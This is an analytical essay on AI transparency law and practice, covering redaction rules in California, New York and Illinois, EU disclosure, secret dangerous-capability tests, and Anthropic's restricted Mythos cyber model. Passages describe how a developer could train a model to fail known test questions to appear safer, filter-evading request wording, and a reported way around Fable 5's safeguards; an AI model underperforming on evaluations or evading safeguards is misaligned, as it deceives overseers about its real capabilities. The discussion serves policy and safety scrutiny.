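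The permitted reasons for redaction don't include the concern that publishing a passage would help rivals move faster. A company with that concern would have to argue that its rivals' progress endangers the public, or call the passage a trade secret. Many passages would qualify as trade secrets, so the company would rarely need to make the harder argument about public danger. Readers might then be unable to tell whether a passage labeled a trade secret was withheld for safety or for commercial reasons. These rules apply only to documents that the law requires, so they probably don't cover voluntary outside reports such as the redacted one on Anthropic.

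A developer that redacts something must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years. But the law doesn't require the developer to send the full version to anyone, and no official has to approve the redactions. The Attorney General can sue over a document that doesn't comply and would presumably ask for the full version then, but would first need a reason to suspect a violation.

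That reason could come from an employee. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues that the company has broken the law. It also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they do so reasonably and in good faith. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of any large developer's annual revenue.

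### One passage under the rules

Suppose that a large developer has tested whether its model could help an amateur grow a dangerous microbe. Its draft transparency report contains the following passage, invented for illustration, with the hazardous details left general:

> With the model's help, volunteers completed 41 percent of the steps for growing microbe M, compared with 18 percent using a search engine. Most failed at step S. Before the test, we improved the model's performance with training method T. Our filter missed requests worded in style W. Our limit for release is 50 percent.

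| Part of the passage | Possible ground for redaction | What the note to readers could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Microbe M and step S | Public safety | That the developer removed an organism's name and a laboratory step |
| Training method T | Trade secrets | That it removed a method for improving test performance |
| Wording style W | Cybersecurity or public safety | That it removed a way past the filter |
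| The two scores and the limit | None that is convincing | Nothing, because it should publish them |

With these redactions, a reader would still learn that the model more than doubled the volunteers' success and came within nine points of the company's limit. That's enough to argue that the 50 percent limit is too high, or that the company should fix the filter before releasing the model, but not enough to judge whether microbe M was a sensible choice or whether method T brought out everything the model could do. The law also wouldn't require the company to restore the sentence about style W after fixing the filter.

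A less scrupulous company might also remove the 41 percent, arguing that a rival could use it to compare models. The company would then have to state in the note that a test result was missing, and a journalist could ask why.

The company could hide the number more easily by leaving it out. The law requires only a summary of the results, so the company could write that "the model remained below our limit for release". Because this sentence contains no redaction, the duty to explain redactions would not apply. Readers would learn less than they would from the redacted passage, and they would have no sign that something was missing. The ban on misleading statements might help in an extreme case, but the sentence is true. California could close the gap by requiring developers to publish the assessment itself, with redactions, instead of a summary.

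### New York copies California, and Illinois adds an auditor

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. From 1 January 2027, the act will require large developers to publish safety protocols for frontier models developed, deployed or operating in the state. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendments kept most of the transparency requirements but brought the act closer to SB 53, partly by defining large developers by revenue instead of computing power.

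New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California does. But lawmakers dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier versions of the act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The audits would have provided an independent check on what the companies write.

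Illinois kept the audit requirement in its bill, SB 315, which passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to none (LegiScan's *IL SB0315*). When the governor signed it on 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Much of the law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, follows SB 53 word for word, including the grounds for redaction and the duty to explain them.

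From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor can see the unredacted version of everything the developer publishes under the act, but the developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material at the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

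The auditor acts as Bruno's independent reviewer, who reads the details in confidence and vouches for them in public. In the invented example, she could look up microbe M and check that the score was 41 percent. Because the redaction rules are among the requirements under audit, she could also report that a redaction was unnecessary. The act requires her to judge whether the company complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework, but not whether a 50 percent limit is wise.

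Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions". The developer makes those redactions itself, so it can remove criticism of its other redactions if it can claim one of the permitted grounds.

The state doesn't get the full report either. The developer sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, and the permitted redactions still apply if they ask for access. The act exempts unredacted audit reports that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently thought officials might obtain some. But an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a clearer right to read the evidence than the officials who enforce the law.

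Critics of the bill worried about who would do the audits. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that in May 2026 John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, said nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Senators then added requirements on competence and independence. Ninia Linero of TechNet, an industry group, still objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments. That is a fair objection to having them judge whether a company's risk assessment was adequate, but it applies much less to checking whether the company ran the tests it had promised, which is mostly a question of fact.

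### Europe shows the regulator everything

In July 2025, the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models, those that pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk.

Companies that sign this chapter must give their unredacted safety frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees such models. They must also give it a report on each model that describes the risks and safeguards and explains why they consider the release acceptable. They may redact that report only where national security law requires it, not to protect trade secrets or prevent misuse.

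The public is entitled to much less. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

In the invented example, the AI Office would learn the name of microbe M and the details of method T, but a European citizen might learn nothing. A Californian would get at least a summary, but no state official would have a right to the redacted details. A legislature could combine the two approaches by requiring full disclosure to a regulator and publication of a redacted version. The regulator could then compare the two versions.

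### Are the most useful disclosures harmless?

SB 53 drew on the 2025 California Report on Frontier AI Policy by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, which the governor had commissioned. Legislators amended the bill to add more of the report's recommendations, such as disclosures about capability thresholds, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

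The report found that the industry was opaque about how it acquired data, kept its models safe and secure, and tested them before release, and about what effects they had afterwards. It argued that most useful disclosures about these subjects would endanger neither security nor trade secrets. SB 53's list suggests that this is broadly right, since a criminal gains almost nothing from knowing who approves a release or whether a company uses outside evaluators, and a competitor gains little more.

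One objection to counting disclosures is that many harmless facts may not help a citizen whose question depends on one other fact, such as a hazardous detail of a test. The report's claim can therefore be true of most disclosures and still fail for the most important decisions. The claim is stronger for rules than for individual releases.

Another objection is that facts that are harmless separately can be harmful together. A company might publish its threshold in one document, a test score in another and a list of safeguards in a third. Someone who reads all three could learn which model is nearly dangerous enough for his purpose and which safeguard he must defeat. A company that reviews each document separately could miss the combined risk.

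The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, and the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations opposed it unless amended. A serious argument against laws like this is that they can discourage candour. SB 53 lets the state fine a company for breaking its own framework. A promise to stop at a score of 50 percent therefore creates much more legal risk than a promise to "take appropriate measures", so the vaguest framework may be the safest to publish. This suggests that the law should specify some of the promises itself rather than allow secrecy.

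### What companies disclose in practice

Two studies from December 2025 measured what companies published just before SB 53 took effect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, covering how each built its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. A company earned a point for each indicator on which it disclosed enough.

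The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall may reflect changes to the index, which used new indicators and scored some companies for the first time. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happened after people started using their models.

IBM's score supports the California Report, because it shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the index's list and stay in business. But IBM wasn't competing to build the most capable model, so it had fewer secrets worth stealing and less dangerous findings to report. The index also gives every indicator the same weight, so a company could score well by describing its data while saying little about weapons. Bommasani worked on both the index and the California Report, so they are not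 wholly independent evidence.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the study that gave one developer a zero for consulting the public, looked more closely at catastrophic risk. It graded the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that work.

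Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Almost no company stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate, or specified which capabilities would make it pause development. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so the highest scorer could have gained 17 points by adopting and publishing practices that at least one other company had already published. This is good evidence that fear of misuse doesn't explain most of the gaps.

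The study could grade only what companies had written. A low score may mean that a company manages risk badly, or that it manages risk well and doesn't describe how. Readers can't tell which, and SB 53 won't always help them. The law requires a company to describe its thresholds, but not to set a numerical limit on risk or a point at which it would pause.

### The White House's framework and Accord

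The federal government has relied on voluntary agreements. On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order that led to a framework for vetting the most capable models before release. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others had reviewed the framework in August, but that the White House had no plans to publish it. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to release it.

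The framework isn't a deep secret in Pozen's sense, since everyone knows it exists. But it fails the test of second-order publicity, because citizens can't debate a rule they haven't read. Secrecy is also an odd way to protect the integrity of the vetting, because the White House had already shown the framework to the developers, who are best placed to prepare a model for a test.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The Accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the signing). It gave no dates. The White House published deadlines on 3 December, after officials had met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI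 labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Announce which technical controls it plans to introduce, and when |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic internal standards for the controls |
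| End of January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet to check that it is complying |

None of these five commitments requires a company to publish any of its auditor's findings. Only the plan for technical controls involves announcing anything. Stan also points out that the commitments set no date by which auditors must finish. A company could hire an auditor by December 31, keep the report private, and still meet the deadline.

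The auditors' qualifications are another concern. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter rules on who may do them, but the question still needs an answer. If the findings stay private, outsiders can't judge auditors by their reports, and a company that wants an easy audit risks little by choosing a lenient auditor.

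Starting in 2028, companies that meet Illinois's definition of a large frontier developer will have to publish a redacted audit report, whatever they do under the Accord. Until then, the companies that hired the federal auditors will largely decide whether the auditors' findings are published.

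## Testing for dangerous capabilities without publishing the tests

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but not the tests behind them. Developers and government institutes keep many of those tests secret, especially in biology and hacking. Someone who reads that a model stayed below a danger threshold usually has to trust that the test was good.

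### The parts of a test

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help with serious harm, such as making weapons or attacking computer systems. Its designers start with a threat, for example an untrained person with a small budget who wants to grow a known pathogen. They pick a skill that this person lacks and a model might supply, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. Then they write questions that require the skill, agree on the correct answers, and decide how to grade the model's responses.

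Evaluators also have to draw out the model's full capabilities, which they call elicitation. A model that refuses every question scores zero, but an attacker may find a way past the refusals. Careful evaluators also test a version without safeguards, and may give it tools, better instructions or several attempts. Finally, someone has to decide what score would count as dangerous, preferably before seeing the result.

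| Part of the test | What it involves | Risk of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Tasks that stand in for steps in an attack | Attackers could learn from them, and future models could memorise them |
| Answer key | Correct answers, or a guide to grading longer ones | The same risks, but greater |
| Scoring | Points for each question, and who awards them | Very little |
| Elicitation | Tools, instructions and training that bring out the model's best | Attackers could copy ways around safeguards, and rivals could copy training methods |
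| Threshold | The score that would change a decision | A developer could aim to stay just below it |

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. Many of them concern dull facts that wouldn't help an attacker, such as the number of questions, the graders' qualifications and how often the graders disagreed. These facts can change what a score means. One of the paper's invented examples treats a score below 60 percent as strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills. Suppose a model scores 55 percent. The usual margin of error is:

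margin = 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of questions)

With 48 questions, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the model's true level could easily be above 60 percent. With 800 questions, the margin is about 3.4 points, and the result is fairly reliable. If a company reports only that its model "scored below our threshold," readers can't tell how reliable the result is, and withholding that information protects no one.

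### Why evaluators hide the questions

One reason not to publish the tests is that they could be misused. A question about a failed experiment may describe most of the procedure, and the answer key may supply the rest. Even the questions alone show which steps experts consider difficult, and so where an attacker should concentrate.

The other reason is contamination. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a published question and its answer may end up in the training data of a later model, which can then recite the answer without having the skill. Suppose a model can answer 40 percent of a 200-question test without having memorised any answers. If it has memorised 50 answers and gets 40 percent of the other 150 questions right, it scores 110, or 55 percent.

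In a test for dangerous capabilities, this makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which errs on the side of caution. But a developer that knows the questions could cause the opposite error by training a model to fail 100 of the 200 while leaving the underlying skill intact. A model that could really answer 60 percent would then score 30 percent. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, but they don't accuse any AI company of similar manipulation.

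Evaluators keep test questions secret for two reasons, which call for different kinds of secrecy. One is contamination, where a model sees the questions in training. This can spoil even harmless questions, but they only need to stay secret while the evaluator is using them. The other is that some questions contain hazardous information, such as a recipe for a weapon, which stays dangerous after the test is retired. Contamination is also a reason to hide questions from the developer, whereas the developer's own biosecurity staff may need to see the hazardous ones. If a developer writes its own secret test, secrecy keeps the questions off the internet but doesn't stop the developer from training its model to fail them.

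### What test makers have published

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to build a test they could safely publish in full. Their Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) had 4,157 multiple-choice questions, with 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on hacking and 412 on chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to write. The questions covered knowledge that comes before, is closely related to or forms one component of making a weapon, but did not ask how to make one.

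At least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of each question. In biology and chemistry, two more experts judged whether each question gave away sensitive information. Lawyers reviewed the whole set for compliance with American export controls. The researchers removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive and kept them as a private test.

This let the researchers check whether the public questions were a good substitute for the private ones. They trained two models to lose hazardous knowledge, a technique called unlearning. The score of one model, Yi-34B, fell from 76.3 to 30.9 percent on the public biology questions, where guessing would score 25 percent. Before and after the training, each model did about as well on the private questions as on the public ones.

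That is encouraging, though the evidence comes from two models and one unlearning method. It suggests that scores on the public questions track scores on the secret ones, but it doesn't show that either set measures the ability to make a weapon. Li and colleagues accept this. They think that a low score probably means a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

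Publishing the questions let other researchers use them, as O'Brien and colleagues did in their work on filtering training data. It also exposed problems. McCaslin and colleagues cite a finding that models' scores on the biology questions levelled off well below 100 percent, which may mean that some answers in the key are wrong. Outsiders can find such errors only if they can run the test.

The Virology Capabilities Test, by Jasper Götting and colleagues (2025), covers more practical knowledge than WMDP and is less open. Its 322 questions, some with images, are about problems that virologists meet in the laboratory. For each question, a model has to pick all the true statements from a list. With five statements, a random guess would succeed about once in 32 times, compared with once in four on WMDP. Expert virologists who could use the internet averaged 22.1 percent on questions chosen to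 suit their specialities. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8 percent and beat 94 percent of the experts.

Götting and colleagues published these results but restricted access to the question set. The results were also an attention hazard, because potential attackers could learn from them that a chatbot could give expert laboratory advice. But anyone could already ask the chatbot, and officials who oversee dangerous research needed to know about this ability.

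Britain's AI Security Institute mostly publishes aggregate results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 stated that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 gave the average number of steps the model completed in a simulated attack, but no instructions for carrying them out. Readers can use such figures to compare models and follow a trend, but not to tell whether the simulated network was as well defended as a real bank's.

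Government institutes from several countries have discussed how much evaluators should share without settling it, according to the AI Security Institute. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators explain why they developed a test and which risks it covers. Companies can do that without revealing the test's contents. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, describes a category of private tests based on work that leads directly to harmful biological agents, or on deliberate stand-ins for those agents.

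*Artificial Intelligence*, released by the US Government Accountability Office in November 2026, concluded from covert tests of four chatbots that common AI platforms could produce viable attack plans. It gave only limited details.

### Does a secret test measure real danger?

The main drawback of secrecy is that outside experts can't tell whether the questions are good. A test may be harder than the attack it stands for, which can make a dangerous model look safe, or too easy to pass with textbook knowledge, which can make a harmless model look dangerous. In McCaslin and colleagues' invented test with the 60 percent threshold, about 30 percent of the questions concern laboratory techniques that most attackers probably wouldn't need. A virologist who read the test would notice this, but couldn't learn it from the score alone.

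Evaluators can measure danger more directly by giving one group of people a model and another group only the internet, then comparing how well they do on a hazardous task. They then don't have to rely on a quiz to predict what people could achieve, but they may still want to keep the task secret.

One remedy is to publish sample questions. McCaslin and colleagues ask for at least one question with its answer, with any dangerous parts blacked out and a note on how typical the question is. Their example leaves out the pathogen, the genetic change and the laboratory steps, but still shows that a correct answer requires a full protocol, not just a definition. It also lists the question's difficulty as 54th percentile.

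A developer that chooses which sample questions to publish could pick the one good question in a bad test. An outsider could draw the questions at random instead. If a fifth of the questions in a large test were irrelevant, a random draw of ten would include at least one of them about 89 percent of the time. The evaluator would have to replace any questions that were published, and redacting a very hazardous question might leave nothing informative.

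A methods appendix can describe the rest of the test, including who wrote the questions, how the graders worked and which version of the model the developer tested. These details make careless work easier to spot. But readers still can't check that the description is true, or that the developer hasn't left out a test with an alarming result. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that their criteria cover only the reporting, so a report could meet them even if the tests were badly flawed.

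One recommendation is that the developer show details too sensitive to publish to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report. An outside evaluator with full access can catch a false description of the test and say whether its questions are relevant. Readers need to know exactly what the evaluator vouched for, because "we confirm that the test contains 200 questions" is a much weaker statement than "we think a model that fails this test could not help a novice".

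Full access also doesn't guarantee a fresh opinion, because few people have the expertise to write or judge such tests. Staff of one non-profit, SecureBio, worked on WMDP, the Virology Capabilities Test and McCaslin and colleagues' criteria. An evaluator that writes its own questions is more likely to find a mistake than one that only reviews the developer's questions, but it needs access to the model, which the developer can refuse. Secure enclaves and similar technology may make access less risky to grant.

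### When an evaluator finds a flaw

Outside evaluators also have to decide what to do with their own dangerous findings. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy on disclosing the vulnerabilities they discover. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, treats security flaws differently from behavioural ones in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026.

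Under the policy, a security flaw is a reproducible weakness that nearly everyone agrees is bad, that attackers could soon use to do harm, and that the developer can feasibly fix. This includes ordinary software vulnerabilities and the most serious ways around a model's safeguards, such as a trick that works on almost any request. Transluce generally tells the developer first. If the system is already public, Transluce usually publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to an extension and the developer is making a real effort to fix the flaw.

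Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing findings about behavioural flaws, such as flattery, manipulation, deception and harmful responses to people in mental distress. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect people in the meantime. If a chatbot encourages delusions and nobody knows how to stop it, waiting 60 days to publish mainly keeps customers from choosing a safer product.

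This is sensible and fits Shevlane and Dafoe's view that disclosure depends on whether defenders can use the information. The difficult cases are dangerous flaws that nobody can fix, such as a way around the safeguards of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The policy lets Transluce withhold details indefinitely if publishing them would do more harm than good. Transluce can also hold back some of the prompts that expose a flaw, to check later whether the developer fixed the general problem or only the published examples.

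A wider exception covers evaluations under a binding agreement with the developer. If a non-disclosure agreement prevents Transluce from following its own policy, it promises only to act in the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows. Evaluators with privileged access know the most about a model, but they are also the most likely to sign such agreements, which may leave them less free than others to discuss it. METR's report on Anthropic, for instance, was published with passages missing.

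### Britain's testers wait for Washington

The UK AI Security Institute has no legal right to test American models before release. In September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without submitting it to the institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that the company had never bypassed the institute before. Anthropic said in its announcement that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other countries.

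Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), officials wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, and one official added, "Because they're American companies".

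OpenAI's actions are less clear. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that the institute would not get to test the models the two companies had launched on 22 September, but neither company had responded to a request for confirmation. OpenAI also declined to comment to Bloomberg, so it gave no public reason. The institute had tested OpenAI's Astra model earlier that month.

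The White House's argument resembles the one for coordinated disclosure. If a model can find flaws in American power stations, it makes some sense to patch those flaws before more people get access to the model. But the institute also does defensive work, and Britain has its own power stations to protect. Any extra risk of a leak from the institute's testers has to be weighed against the value of another team looking for problems. The public also could not compare the American tests with the British ones, because the White House was refusing to publish its framework for vetting models.

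The White House reversed its request in October. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). But he warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

In a written answer of 3 December, recorded in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), Chris Elmore said for the Foreign Office that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". He didn't name the models. The institute could publish a list of the models it had tested, with the dates and the kind of access it had, without revealing the test questions. Members of Parliament could then see which released models it had not tested.

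## Restricting a model to chosen organisations: Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Like government testers, other organisations depended on a developer for access to a model in 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after the programme the company launched that day, lists eleven partners that received access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, but Anthropic did not name them.

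### What the model could do

Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws that developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to that machine. OpenBSD's developers fixed it after Anthropic told them. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison describes tracing the fix in OpenBSD's public records and finding that the surrounding code was indeed 27 years old.

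Anthropic also tested the model on flaws in the Firefox browser that a later version had fixed. Mythos Preview turned them into working attacks 181 times, while the company's previous best model had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* confirmed that the model was a step up from earlier ones.

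On the day of the announcement, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026), a 244-page account of the model's abilities and behaviour. The company had never before published a system card for a model that the public couldn't use. According to a footnote, its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. Outsiders therefore couldn't have learned from that policy when Anthropic would restrict a model because of its hacking skills, or which organisations would get access.

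### A head start for defenders

A software flaw does little harm until somebody finds it, and until recently few people had the skill to find one. Attackers with a model like Mythos Preview could search for flaws easily, so Anthropic wanted defenders to search first. This works only if defenders can repair the flaws they find before attackers get a comparable model.

Anthropic published early figures on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, mostly in their own software. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as serious. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of these and confirmed that 62.4 percent were serious. If the others were similar, then:

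serious flaws ≈ 6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870

By that date, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had repaired 75, or about 2 percent of the estimated total. The real number was probably somewhat higher, because some projects fix flaws without announcing it. Many maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for a repair, but some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

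The shortage was therefore of people to check and repair flaws. A large company can assign staff to its own code, but an open-source project may have nobody to spare. At launch, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model but only $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. That looks lopsided in hindsight, although the model can also write patches, and in August the company added $35 million in credits for open-source security.

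### How access widened

Almost from the start, the American government influenced who received access. In late April the White House opposed a plan to add about 70 companies, citing concerns about security and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* (2026). Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

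On 2 June Anthropic announced a larger expansion, to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes them as mostly providers of critical infrastructure, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among the recipients.

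A week later, Anthropic split the next version into Claude Fable 5, for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Both were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for Mythos 5. It could offer two versions because it kept the weights on computers it controlled. But Fable 5's safeguards also blocked some legitimate security work, so defenders without access to Mythos 5 had a less useful tool.

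On 12 June the American government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. To comply, the company switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

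In August Anthropic found a way to protect more organisations without letting them instruct the model directly. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), a business customer could have Mythos 5 scan its code and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but couldn't ask it to write an attack. This form of structured access makes the choice of recipients less important, since a hospital can benefit from a security product without qualifying for access to the model.

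On 6 October the company opened applications for three levels of access to its most capable models and moved the members of Project Glasswing into the highest level. It has continued to split its models into restricted and public versions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the newest restricted model and the public Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model.

### Should Anthropic have chosen?

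Willison thinks the restriction was justified. He acknowledges that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but he finds the danger credible, partly because of software maintainers' reports. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, had recently seen AI-written bug reports change from obvious rubbish to real findings. Willison was not one of the trusted partners, but he thought giving them extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

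The security expert Bruce Schneier largely agrees about the restriction. In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026), he calls it the kind of responsible disclosure that researchers have long wanted, and thinks it was sensible to begin with the largest software vendors. But he objects to a private company deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. If the company overlooks a flaw in a hospital's software, the people harmed will have had no say in that decision.

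Schneier also worried about unusual software, such as the programs that run medical devices, factories and regional banks. Language models do best on material similar to their training data, so Mythos Preview might find little in these programs without guidance. An attacker who knows the field could guide it to a flaw that Anthropic's engineers would never think to look for. He therefore wanted academics and specialists to have access as well as large companies. Wider access would create more accounts to steal or misuse, but specialists could work under supervision or receive only scan results.

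The choice among countries is harder to defend. In June Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Favouring such partners is a reasonable way to protect as many people as possible, and repairs to widely used software help small countries too. But if a country of five million people runs its power grid on its own unusual software, an attack could leave the whole country without electricity, and the number of people affected would still be only a twentieth of Anthropic's figure. Its citizens would reasonably want their own cybersecurity agency to have the model.

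If Anthropic instead favoured trustworthy governments, it would have to decide which ones are trustworthy. It would need a policy for an ally that is becoming less democratic, for two rival governments that both claim to run a country, and for a powerful state that demands whatever its neighbour received. Even a simple rule like "give it to defenders first" requires someone to decide who counts as a defender. Company staff have no mandate to decide these questions, and the next developer to reach a new level of capability might decide them differently. A public body could set the criteria, and an independent regulator could apply them and hear appeals.

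No such body was ready in April 2026, and waiting for one would have shortened defenders' head start. Anthropic suggested that an independent organisation might eventually take over this kind of work. The American government was the nearest substitute, but it answers only to American voters, and its directive of 12 June cut off every foreign user at once. Anthropic still reviews applications for the highest level of access with that government's help, so a power company abroad has to satisfy both.

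Anthropic also stood to make money from Mythos Preview. After their free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for access for two months, and points out that selective access lets developers earn money from dangerous models while keeping them from criminals. OpenAI was vetting users for a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards. None of this shows that the companies exaggerated the danger, but a company that profits from selective access is poorly placed to decide alone who qualifies.

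### What had to be secret

| Information | Need for secrecy | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired flaws | Strong, until users have installed a repair | Totals, and coded fingerprints of many flaws |
| False alarms | None | Partial figures in May |
| Criteria for access | Little | General descriptions at first, detailed requirements in October |
| Recipients | Some | Eleven partners, and the industries of later ones |
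| End date | None | A condition for wider release, but no date |
| Appeals | None | A right to reapply, but no outside appeal |

Anthropic had a very strong reason to keep the unrepaired flaws secret, because attackers could have used the details to exploit them. It followed the usual practice of coordinated disclosure and told the maintainers first. For many flaws it also published a hash, a short code calculated from a document. When the company later publishes the document, anyone can repeat the calculation to check that nobody has altered the text.

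Schneier's main complaint about the evidence was that Anthropic had shown the model's successes but not its rate of false alarms. The company had reported that experts agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89 percent of 198 cases, but a model can rate real flaws accurately and still report many imaginary ones. Anthropic partly answered him in its May update, which reported that 90.6 percent of the 1,752 findings reviewers checked were real flaws. But the model had rated all of those findings as serious, and it had also reported nearly 17,000 less serious ones. Anthropic could have published error rates for both groups without revealing any of the flaws.

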